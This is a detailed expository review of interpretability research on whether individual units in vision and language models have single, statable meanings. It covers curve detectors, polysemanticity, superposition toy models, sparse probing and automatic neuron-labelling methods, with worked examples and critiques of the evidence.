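Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing orientations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates the list of a layer's activations, x, as

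x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant list, each d is a direction and each f is the strength of that dictionary feature for the current input. Training includes a penalty on the strengths, so that most of them are zero for any one input. In the part of layer 3b that contains the curve units, Gorton used eight times as many features as there were units. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve units, while others responded to curves in several of the gaps.

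She also examined one of the double-curve units. It consisted mainly of three features, one for each of the two orientations and one that still responded to both. When she trained autoencoders with a higher penalty, the double feature became weaker and the single ones became stronger. This suggests that the double feature was at least partly a by-product of the method, and that the network represents two separate curve features that share a unit.

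Gorton describes her paper as a very early report, and it gives examples rather than a survey. Still, someone who looked only for units with a clear label would have found ten good curve detectors and missed other curves that the layer represents.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, go further in *Structuring Sparsity*, arguing that both the units and Gorton's features are fragments of one continuous structure. As a curve turns through 360°, the layer's pattern of activations moves around a closed loop. Fel and colleagues trained a network that describes a layer with blocks of directions instead of single ones, and one block of 16 directions covered the whole loop. They then split the loop into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on during a full turn. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second wave has the same value for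 a curve and for that curve turned by 180°, and Fel and colleagues use it to explain why some curve units respond at both orientations.

This is a more economical description than a list of separate detectors, but it doesn't show that the units are the wrong place to look. If a unit's response is a smooth, symmetrical bump around its preferred orientation φ, its activation for a curve at orientation θ is itself a sum of such waves:

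activation = c₀ + c₁ cos(θ − φ) + c₂ cos 2(θ − φ) + c₃ cos 3(θ − φ) + …

A family of units with overlapping bumps would therefore trace a closed loop with several waves in it, even if every unit were a perfect curve detector. Fel and colleagues show that the waves they found are far from random, but this doesn't distinguish between the two descriptions.

### A feature, not a concept of the task

The curve units are among the best-documented counterexamples to the claim that no single hidden unit has a meaning we can state. The doubts about weak activations and tiny changes limit how exact the label is, but they don't suggest a better one.

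Curve detectors do not count against Smolensky's conceptual-level claim, because a curve, like an edge, is a finer feature than the dogs and cars that InceptionV1 has to classify. Olah and colleagues report curve units in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, which counts against the invariance claim. However, giving units in different models the same label is weaker evidence than measuring a match between them.

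The family represents even a curve's orientation partly by the pattern of activity across its units, a method called coarse coding. If one unit is at half its maximum activation, the curve may be turned slightly from the unit's preferred orientation, or it may have that orientation but be too flat. The unit's activation alone cannot distinguish these cases, but its neighbours' activations can help, because turning the curve one way makes the neighbour on that side more active.

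The boundary between features and concepts is less clear one layer later. Unit 406 of layer 4a looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles, which is puzzling. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the team thinks "tilted circle in three dimensions" is a better label. A tilted circle is closer to the objects the network has to name, but it is still not the concept of a cup or a pan, because both share it.

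## Units that respond to several unrelated things

Unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, well above the curve detectors, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues use it as their example of a polysemantic neuron.

Olah and colleagues generated images for unit 55 that contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They found no common feature in these images, so they reject the explanation that cats and cars share some visual property that people overlook. By contrast, the dogs and the spoon that activated another unit shared a texture.

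We can still list the three things the unit responds to, so it does little to support the strong claim. But we can't tell from the list what an activation means in a particular picture. A high value could come from a cat or a car, and later layers need input from other units to distinguish the two. Weights also become harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five, the one weight between them covers 25 possible pairs of meanings.

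### A car feature among dog detectors

InceptionV1 has a unit in layer 4c that responds to cars and apparently to little else. Its incoming weights make it respond to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such unit, and the car unit's output goes instead to several units that seem mainly to detect dogs.

Olah and colleagues infer that the mixed units don't result from difficulty in telling cars and dogs apart, because the network had already separated cars from everything else before mixing them with dogs again. They call this mixing superposition and suggest that it saves units for other features. They argue that a later layer could still recover "dog" as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together. Their evidence is the pattern of weights, and they don't measure how well later layers separate dogs from cars.

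A small code shows how such a recovery could work. Here six features share four units, and each feature turns on a different pair.

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cup | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| tree | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bird | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| boat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 1 responds to dogs, cars and cups, and the other three units are just as mixed. Yet a unit in the next layer can detect dogs perfectly by computing ReLU(unit 1 + unit 2 − 1). A dog gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A car gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and a boat gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The other five features work the same way. The code fails when a dog and a boat appear together, because all four units are then on and the next layer detects all six features.

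### Two features in one hidden unit

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image network, so it is hard to prove that the network stores more features than it has units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided the problem by making up the features. Their input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then restore it:

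h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W gives one feature's direction in the hidden layer. Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature back along the same direction it used to store it. Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², the sum of squared errors weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ.

In the smallest case, two features share one hidden unit. With W = (1, −1) and b = 0, the hidden unit's value is x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

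| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden unit | Output (x′₁, x′₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0 |
| 0, 0.6 | −0.6 | 0, 0.6 |
| 0.8, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0 |
| 0.7, 0.7 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The network restores either feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When both occur, they cancel completely if they are equal and partly if they are not. Perfect recovery requires the ReLU, because without it the first input would produce −0.8 for the second feature. Elhage and colleagues point out that a purely linear network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

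Suppose two features share a unit, and each is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the other. Sharing fails only when both are present, which happens in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs. If the network instead gave the unit to one feature and dropped the other, it would fail whenever the dropped feature was present, which is 5% of the time, or 20 times as often.

### The phase change

The advantage of sharing shrinks as features become more common. When both are present, each output in the shared code is wrong by exactly the smaller of the two values, and the square of that averages 1/6. If p is the chance that a feature is present, and the second feature has importance I relative to the first, sharing costs p²(1 + I)/6. A network that drops the second feature does best by always answering with its average value, p/2, which costs I(p/3 − p²/4). Sharing is cheaper if

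I > 2p / (4 − 5p)

When p is 5%, the second feature is worth storing even if it is only 3% as important as the first. It must be 13% as important when p is 20%, and 67% when p is 50%. When p is above 4/7 (about 57%), sharing is not worthwhile even if the two features are equally important.

In this calculation, the best weights jump from (1, 0) to (1, −1) as p falls past the threshold, with no compromise in between. Elhage and colleagues call such a jump a phase change, and they found it in trained networks too. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the chance that a feature is present from 100% down to 1%, and trained ten networks for each combination. The second feature was either left out, stored in superposition or given the dimension to itself, with sharp borders between these outcomes. The borders may differ somewhat from those the formula gives, because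 a trained network can also adjust b and the size of its weights.

Larger versions behaved similarly. With 20 features of decreasing importance and five hidden numbers, the network kept only the five most important features when every feature was always present. As features became rarer, it stored more of them. At first it paired features as opposites, as above, beginning with the less important ones. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, found a matching result in their own toy model, where the best arrangement gives each of the most important features its own unit, makes less important ones share units and ignores the least important.

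Superposition also made the toy network more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Stored features interfere slightly with one another, so an adversary can change the network's output for one feature by making small changes to many. Superposition might explain why the curve detectors' activations sometimes jumped after barely visible changes, but Elhage and colleagues hesitate to say how much it contributes to this kind of failure in real networks.

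### From directions to units

This model shows less about single units than it seems to, because its hidden layer has no activation function. One can rotate the hidden values, adjust the weights to match and get exactly the same outputs, so nothing makes the individual units special. The hidden values can also be negative, which lets the model represent a pair of features in opposite directions, whereas a ReLU unit cannot go below zero. Unit 55 in InceptionV1 responds positively to both cats and cars, so it is closer to the four-unit code above than to W = (1, −1).

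Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five units. The features now lined up with units. When features were common, each unit represented one of them. As features became rarer, polysemantic units appeared, first alongside monosemantic ones in the same network. These results come from the best of 1,000 trained networks for each setting, though typical networks were often similar. A more serious weakness is that the hidden ReLU does nothing useful in this task, and training bypasses it when possible. For example, if the hidden units have adjustable constants, training makes them positive, which keeps the sums in the range where the ReLU changes nothing.

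In the next experiment, the network had to use the ReLU to output the absolute value of each feature. This takes two hidden units per feature, one for ReLU(x) and one for ReLU(−x). The network's 40 units could do this for 20 features without sharing, but Elhage and colleagues supplied 100. When features were rare, the network handled more than 20 by having features share units, so it could calculate with features in superposition as well as store them. The units that carried the most important features tended to stay monosemantic. Many others had one main feature with a large weight and several minor ones with small weights.

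A unit of this last kind would look monosemantic to anyone who inspected only its strongest activations, since nearly all of those come from the main feature. The minor features appear at weaker activations. Researchers have reported the same pattern in language models, which is another reason to distrust labels based on a unit's top images. Elhage and colleagues call the resemblance only suggestive.

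Which features share a unit also matters for the invariance claim. In the toy networks, features that never occur together tended to interfere with one another, while features that often occur together got directions at right angles where there was room. The groupings therefore follow the statistics of the data. If real networks behave the same way, retraining InceptionV1 could produce another unit that responds to both cats and cars, so a unit that recurs in several networks might not have a single meaning.

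### Polysemantic units without superposition

Polysemanticity is observed in a single unit, while superposition is a hypothesis about how a whole layer stores its features. People often use "polysemantic" and "superposition" as if they meant the same thing.

The rotated code for colour and shape is polysemantic without superposition. Both units respond to a mixture of the two features, but because there are only two features for two units, rotating the code back separates them. When features outnumber units, no rotation can give each feature its own direction at right angles to the others, because a layer of m units allows only m such directions. Methods that separate features by rotating a layer will therefore work for the colour and shape code but fail when there are more features than units, where researchers use dictionary features instead.

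Superposition can occur without polysemantic units in a list of numbers that has no privileged basis, such as the list that represents a word at the input of a language model. The list can hold more features than it has numbers, but there was never good reason to expect a single number in it to have a meaning. In a layer of hidden units, superposition forces some units to serve more than one feature, but those units need not look polysemantic if the features are related. The curve units are a mild example, since each responds to a range of neighbouring orientations that the word "curve" describes well.

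### Other explanations for a mixed unit

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that superposition is not the only cause of polysemantic units. In at least some networks, they form even when a layer has enough units for all its features. Before training, random weights connect some features slightly more strongly to one unit than to the others. If two features are both connected most strongly to the same unit, training can strengthen both connections, so that the unit represents both features while other units remain unused.

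Even when a network has ten times as many units as features, some features will probably start out nearest to the same unit by chance. Suppose each of 100 features starts out nearest to one of 1,000 units, chosen at random. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a unit, so about five pairs will do so.

Whether the collisions last is less certain. In the experiments of Lecomte and colleagues, no two features occur in the same input, so sharing a unit causes no errors and training doesn't separate them. If the features sometimes occurred together, sharing would cause errors and training would separate them. Chance therefore explains units that respond to features that seldom occur together, but superposition predicts the same units. Widening the layer and retraining could distinguish the two explanations. Mixed units that result from a shortage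 of units should disappear once the layer has room for every feature, while those that result from chance should become rarer only gradually.

Other researchers doubt that all the apparent mixtures are real. In a 2026 essay, *Neural networks are already clean*, Nick Cammarata, who did much of the work on curve detectors, attributes much apparent polysemanticity to generalisation across related patterns. The fur unit that responded to a spoon fits his account, since it looks polysemantic when its inputs are listed as objects and much less so when they are listed as textures. Unit 55 is harder to explain this way. A defender would have to name a pattern that whiskers and car fronts share, and that pattern would have to predict new activating images better than the three-item list does.

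In language models, the pattern shared by seemingly unrelated inputs may be a word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that tests for polysemantic neurons check whether a neuron responds to several concepts, but not whether the inputs for those concepts share a word. A neuron that is active for both river banks and savings banks may be responding to the word "bank", which is a single, easily stated meaning.

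The way researchers count can also inflate the figures. Haider and colleagues, whose work on activation ranges treats polysemanticity as widespread, call a neuron polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, the most active 30% for positive IMDB film reviews and the most active 30% for negative ones had more than 60% of their neurons in common. Two random selections of 30% would overlap by about 30% by chance. A neuron that is strongly active for any review, or for any English text, would also be in both groups without having two meanings.

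*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that some mixed neurons represent how features combine. A neuron active for "late" and for "party" might be computing something about the pair, such as "fashionable". Claflin's evidence comes from dictionary features in a layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, not single neurons. He added a component for combinations to a sparse autoencoder and trained the two together, which cut the error in reconstructing the layer by 41%. But in an earlier version, about 95% of the correction came from the part of this component that only forms weighted sums. A weighted sum of "late" and "party" cannot express a meaning that arises only when both are present, so most of the improvement is little evidence for the proposal.

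### Holding several words at once

Bowers, Vankov, Damian and Davis reported in 2014 that recurrent networks learned units for single letters or words. These networks, which Gale and colleagues contrasted with AlexNet, seem like the opposite of superposition. Bowers and colleagues varied how many words a network had to hold in short-term memory at once, and the more words it had to hold, the more selective units it learned.

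Bowers and his co-authors use "superposition catastrophe" for the confusion that arises when distributed patterns are active together, as with the dog and the boat in the four-unit code. By "superposition" they mean that two patterns are active in the same units at the same moment. Elhage and colleagues use the word even for features that never occur together.

The two results agree, despite the different vocabulary. In the toy model, features share units when they are rare and get their own when they often occur together. Bowers and his co-authors made their words occur together, and selective units appeared. From the toy model, we would also expect many mixed units in language models, because although a sentence contains many features at once, most of them are extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people who probably appear in fewer than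 one in a million tokens, and two such people will almost never appear in the same place. At one in a million, the formula above favours sharing unless the second feature is less than a two-millionth as important as the first.

The selective units are also evidence against Smolensky's conceptual-level claim, at least for small networks, because they respond to whole words, the items these networks had to remember, rather than to finer features of words. The evidence would be stronger if removing a word's unit also removed the word from the network's memory.

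### Designs that change the share of readable units

If training penalties affect whether features share units, then changing those penalties should change how many units are readable. In the toy model, penalizing the hidden activations removes superposition entirely, but the network then makes more errors. Researchers have tried several less drastic methods in language models.

One of them changes the activation function. In 2022 Elhage and others at the AI company Anthropic introduced the softmax linear unit, which multiplies each unit's weighted sum by that unit's share of the layer's total:

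output of unit i = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ)

Spreading a feature across several units weakens it. In a layer of four units, if a feature puts a sum of 4 into one unit and 0 into the rest, that unit's share is 0.95 and its output is 4 × 0.95 = 3.8. If the feature instead puts a sum of 2 into each unit, which gives a vector of the same length, each unit's share is 0.25 and its output is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

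People who looked briefly at the text that most activated each neuron found a clear meaning for about 60% of neurons in the new models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones. The increase is large, but it rests on quick impressions of the strongest activations, where even a neuron that responds to several unrelated things can seem to have a single meaning. The new function on its own also made the models perform worse. The researchers restored performance by adding a step that rescales the layer's output, but they warned that this step may amplify small activations in which other features are hidden. Some features might therefore have become easier to read while others became harder.

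A second method gives the network more neurons without using them all at once. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Elhage and colleagues had predicted that such models would have less superposition. A neuron for German text, for instance, requires no computation while the model reads French, so there is less to gain from having it respond to something unrelated as well.

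Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested this on 12 language models and 58 concepts, ranging from parts of speech to elements of computer code. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it. They picked the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples and other tokens, then trained simple classifiers on 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 of them. If a classifier using one neuron does nearly as well as one using 64, the concept is not spread across many neurons. They scored the classifiers by F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. For each concept, they kept the score from the best layer and, in mixture-of-experts models, the best expert.

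Single neurons in experts often came close to a perfect score, while those in ordinary models did much worse. The difference narrowed as the classifier received more neurons. Size does not explain the difference, since OLMoE, which uses about one billion weights per token, beat an ordinary model from the same family that uses seven times as many. Scores were also higher in models that send each token to a smaller share of their experts. A Qwen3 model that uses about 6% of its experts per token scored higher than Mixtral, which uses a quarter.

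However, the comparison favours the experts, because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, but tested ordinary layers on all tokens. In the scrambled code for colours and shapes, one unit looked like a perfect circle detector when shown only red things. An expert's neuron may likewise look more selective than it is, because the router has already partly sorted the tokens.

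The method also gives sparser models more chances to score well by luck. If the router spread the 5,000 tokens evenly, an expert in Mixtral would receive 1,250 of them and one in the Qwen3 model only about 300. A quarter of those 300, about 75, would be left for the test. Scores vary more when the test set is small, so the best of many scores is more likely to be a lucky one. Luck could explain some of the trend with sparser routing, but probably not the whole gap between experts and ordinary layers.

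A high score doesn't show that a neuron has only one meaning. The test checks whether some neuron separates a concept from the other tokens in the sample, so a second meaning that seldom occurs there would hardly lower the score. Herbst and colleagues do not claim that experts are fully monosemantic and expect that some superposition remains.

In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others and is less likely to mix unrelated features. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task did not need. The remaining parts were about 16 times smaller than those left in ordinary models that predicted text equally well, and their neurons often matched concepts that people could name.

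This figure measures how compactly a model performs a task, so it is not comparable to the 35% and 60% for softmax linear units. Neurons outside the chosen tasks may be less readable. Models with sparser weights were also less capable at a given size. Larger models eased this trade-off between sparsity and capability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

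## Labelling neurons in language models

### Units that researchers found by hand

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) studied LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are recurrent networks whose units, called cells, can hold a value over many steps. The networks read *War and Peace* or the source code of the Linux operating system one character at a time and predicted the next character. The researchers coloured each character in a passage according to how active a single cell was when the network read it.

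Karpathy and colleagues, picking out cells by eye, found one that switched on at an opening quotation mark and stayed on until the closing one. Another began each line at a high value and fell with every character until the line ended, tracking line length. Both help the network predict text. For example, it can't predict a closing quotation mark unless it has a record that a quotation is open. During training, errors travelled back through only 100 characters, yet the quote cell tracked a quotation about 230 characters long. Many other cells had no role that the researchers could recognise.

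In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported a more abstract unit. They trained a similar network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, again to predict the next character. When they used its activations to classify reviews as positive or negative, they noticed that the classifier relied mostly on one unit. On film reviews from IMDB, a classifier using only this unit was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 92.9% for one using all 4,096. Fixing the unit at a high or low value while the network generated reviews made them positive or negative.

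Whether a reviewer liked a film is a property of the whole review, and people discuss it consciously. The sentiment unit is therefore harder to reconcile with Smolensky's conceptual-level claim than an edge or curve detector is. But the two accuracies don't show that the other 4,095 units lack this information, because a classifier gains little from units that repeat what it already has. Sentiment is also unusually useful for predicting the text of product reviews.

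Neither study surveyed a whole network. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) came closer in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, which treats each MLP neuron of a transformer as a pair of weight lists:

output of the MLP = *f*(x · k₁)v₁ + *f*(x · k₂)v₂ + …

Here x is the list of numbers for the current token. The incoming weights kᵢ determine when neuron i is active, and when it is active, it adds its outgoing weights vᵢ to the token's list. Geva and colleagues chose ten neurons at random from each of the 16 layers of a model trained on Wikipedia. For each neuron, they collected the 25 pieces of text that activated it most and asked annotators to find patterns that occurred in at least three of them.

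The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as texts that end with the same word, while patterns in the upper layers more often concerned the topic. A random sample is better evidence than a few chosen cells, but counting a pattern that appears in only three texts out of 25 is a lenient standard. The average of 3.6 also doesn't mean that a typical neuron has three or four meanings. If a neuron's texts all concern the army and many of them end in "battalion", an annotator could list two patterns for one meaning.

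### How many neurons a property takes

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, started from properties of text instead of neurons. Their method, sparse probing, is the one that Herbst and colleagues later used on mixture-of-experts models. Given two groups of texts, such as passages in French and passages in other languages, it trains a classifier on the k neurons that best separate them:

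probability of the property = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ + b)

The a's are the neurons' activations and σ is the S-shaped function. The researcher starts with k = 1, increases k step by step and measures how much the classifier improves.

Gurnee and colleagues tested more than 100 properties in seven models of the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. One neuron, usually in the middle layers, was often enough to detect a property of the whole context, such as the language of a passage or the programming language of some code. Detecting compound words such as "social security" took several neurons in the early layers. Each of those neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases, but together they picked out the right one, as one would expect if the layer stores phrases in superposition. Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, but some properties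 split into finer ones as models grew and others barely changed.

However, a property that needs two neurons is not always in superposition. In the colour-and-shape code, the best single unit for "red circle" is also on for one other item, so its F1 score is 0.67 if all items are equally common. In the code that stores six features in four units, the best single unit for "dog" is also on for two other features, so it scores 0.5. Using two units raises the score to 1 in both codes, but only the six-feature code has more features than units. In the colour-and-shape code, both units have simple labels, and "red circle" is a combination of them.

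### Explanations that a model writes and tests

Sparse probing finds only the properties that someone has thought to test. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 propose the labels instead. They applied the method to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model:

1. Run a large amount of text through GPT-2 XL and find the excerpts that activate the neuron most.
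2. Show GPT-4 several of these excerpts, with the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what the neuron responds to. The answer is a short phrase or sentence.
3. Give GPT-4 this explanation and other excerpts without their activations, and have it predict the activation at each token. Bills and colleagues call this simulating the neuron.
4. Correlate the simulated activations with the real ones.

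The correlation is the explanation's score:

score = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

Here sᵢ is the simulated activation at token i, aᵢ is the real one, and s̄ and ā are their averages. A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

The score depends much more on strong activations than on weak ones. Suppose the real activations at four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 4, and the simulated ones are 0, 10, 0 and 0. The explanation misses one of the two tokens that activate the neuron, but the score is still 0.87.

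One neuron responded to Marvel comics and their characters. GPT-4 described it as responding to "references to movies, characters, and entertainment", a plausible but overly broad explanation that scored only about 0.34. The explanations for most neurons scored poorly. The table shows how many neurons had high-scoring explanations in two tests, one using half random excerpts and half excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly, and the other using only random excerpts.

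| Score | Strongest and random excerpts | Random excerpts only |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 5,203 (1.7%) | 732 (0.2%) |
| Above 0.9 | 189 (0.06%) | 86 (0.03%) |

A score of 0.7 means the explanation accounts for only about half of the variance in the activations, since 0.7² = 0.49. More than 98% of the neurons had no explanation that reached that score. Scores tended to be lower in later layers and in larger models.

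A score may be low because GPT-4 wrote a poor explanation, or because it wrote a good one and then simulated the neuron badly. The neuron may also respond to something that no short sentence can describe. Bills and colleagues had people write explanations too, and these also scored poorly in absolute terms, so GPT-4's writing can't have been the only problem.

Automatic labelling has nevertheless become routine. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of model components, had 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations by November 2026, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

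### Labels that fail on other texts

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues had already shown how a convincing label can mislead, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They studied BERT, an older Google language model, and collected the sentences that activated a neuron most in each of several data sets, including encyclopedia articles, books and questions from a website. The top sentences within one data set often shared an obvious theme, but the same neuron's top sentences in another data set could have a different theme.

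The same thing happens in the scrambled code for colours and shapes, where the unit appears to detect circles when the objects are red and squares when they are blue.

In real data, the cause is usually less simple. A collection of questions covers only a small part of what people write, so the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly may resemble one another for reasons that have little to do with the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues' neurons, like those of Haider and colleagues, were entries in the list of numbers that the model keeps for each token, so the illusion may be weaker in MLP neurons. But testing a label on a second collection of texts is an easy precaution for both kinds.

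Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the explanations from Bills and colleagues' project more directly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active for everything the explanation describes and for nothing else. If the explanation is "days of the week", the neuron makes an error if it misses one of the seven days or responds to "January". Simulation scores can hide both kinds of error, because the test excerpts may contain "Monday" many times but never "Thursday".

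They also tested whether the model uses the neuron in the way the explanation suggests. They copied a neuron's activation from one text into the model's processing of another and checked whether the output changed accordingly. If a neuron carried the day of the week, copying its activation from a text about Monday into one about Friday should move the model's answer towards Monday. Even the explanations with the highest scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the expected kind. The false positives and misses are stronger evidence against the explanations than the lack of effect, since a model may represent the day in several neurons, and changing one of them may not be enough to change the answer even if its label is right.

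### Several descriptions for one neuron

If a neuron responds to several things, a one-sentence description of it has to be either vague or incomplete. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, PRISM, that instead gives each neuron five descriptions. PRISM collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activation range and sorts them into five groups of similar texts. A language model then describes what the 20 most strongly activating excerpts in each group have in common.

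The researchers test a description by having a language model write ten texts that fit it, then comparing the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The score is the chance that a text written for the description activates the neuron more strongly than a random text does, so a useless description would score 0.5.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
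| One description, from earlier automatic methods | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| PRISM, average of five descriptions | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| PRISM, best of five descriptions | 0.85 | 0.71 |

On GPT-2 XL, PRISM's best description scores clearly higher than the earlier method of Bills and colleagues, but its average description is only about as good. On Llama, the average is close to guessing. Choosing the best of five descriptions also raises the score by luck. With ten texts against 1,000, a useless description's score would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the best of five would average about 0.61 if their scores were independent. PRISM's best-of-five scores of 0.85 and 0.71 are still higher, which means that at least one description usually contains something true about the neuron.

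PRISM always makes five groups, so the five descriptions are not evidence that the neuron has five meanings. Kopf and colleagues instead measure how similar the descriptions are to one another. By this measure, a neuron in layer 47 that earlier researchers had called "possibly monosemantic" responds to very different things. However, PRISM ranks 512-token excerpts by the neuron's average activation across each excerpt. A neuron that responds strongly to one rare word would have a low average even in texts that contain the word, so the method works better for neurons that respond to a topic than for those that respond to a single word.

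*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions per neuron vary. A language model writes a broad explanation of the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly, then splits it into single conditions. A clustering program merges conditions that mean nearly the same thing. The model then rewrites each cluster's description for up to five rounds, proposing eight versions each time and keeping the one with the best simulation score.

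Liu and colleagues tested this method on the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three language models. Llama neurons got about five descriptions on average, and Gemma and Qwen neurons got between two and three. Rewriting the descriptions raised the average scores by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of Llama. Some of that gain may be luck, since the method keeps the best of up to 40 versions.

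The number of descriptions a neuron receives is a poor measure of how many meanings it has. An earlier automatic method labelled one Llama neuron as responding to American towns, often ones with a university, such as Corvallis and Rolla. NeuronScope gives the same neuron three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns with notable institutions, and the names of towns anywhere in the world. Each description includes, or nearly includes, the one before it, so they seem to be three attempts at one label. Other neurons look more like real mixtures. One in the same layer has separate descriptions for words with altered spelling, irregular strings of letters, and unusual runs of vowels or consonants, though all three concern odd spelling.

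### The neurons of a recent model

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that the pessimism about single neurons went too far. They work at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting neural networks, and studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its neurons differ from those of GPT-2 XL because each one calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and multiplies them:

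activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

The first sum, g, acts as a gate. When g is 4, the activation is about 7.9 if u is 2 and about −7.9 if u is −2. When g is −4, the gate is almost closed and the activation stays near zero for either value of u. Such a neuron can therefore have both a strong positive response and a strong negative one. Researchers call these its two poles, and each may need its own label. Labelling a neuron from only its highest activations leaves out the negative pole.

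Tigges and colleagues first tested how much weak activations matter by removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts for each input. The model's error at predicting text rose by only 2.9%. The neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile of their range or below the 3rd. This partly answers an old objection to labels based on strong activations, because the model mostly depends on those activations. However, the 2.9% is an average over ordinary text, and error could rise more on rare tasks.

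Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped texts where these connections were similar into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. This standard differs from that of the earlier studies because two texts that look unrelated can belong to one mode if the neuron does the same job in both. Whether the texts resemble each other is a secondary question.

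Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model used each description to distinguish texts that activate the neuron from random texts, and was right 95% of the time. This comparison is easy because random texts rarely come close to the description. If a neuron responded only to ice hockey, the label "sport" would usually be enough to rule out random texts, but it would wrongly predict that articles about tennis activate the neuron, an error that Huang and colleagues' test would catch.

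The simulation test is harder. Removing a neuron damages the model's output. For strong activations, replacing the neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Bills and colleagues had also tried scoring explanations by their effect on the output, but the two studies differ too much to compare directly. The agents could also write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Like the drawn curves in the work on InceptionV1, such texts show that the description identifies something the neuron responds to, but they don't rule out that it responds to other things too.

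Related work supports some of this optimism. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that many of the features researchers extract from late layers with a second network are close copies of single neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the output and reports that it adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron could still add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

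Shone and Dunlap also give an example of a label that misses a neuron's effect on the output. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" to the output when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the authorship of the fourth Gospel. These prompts have little in common except the next word. The automatic label describes only when the neuron is active and doesn't mention John.

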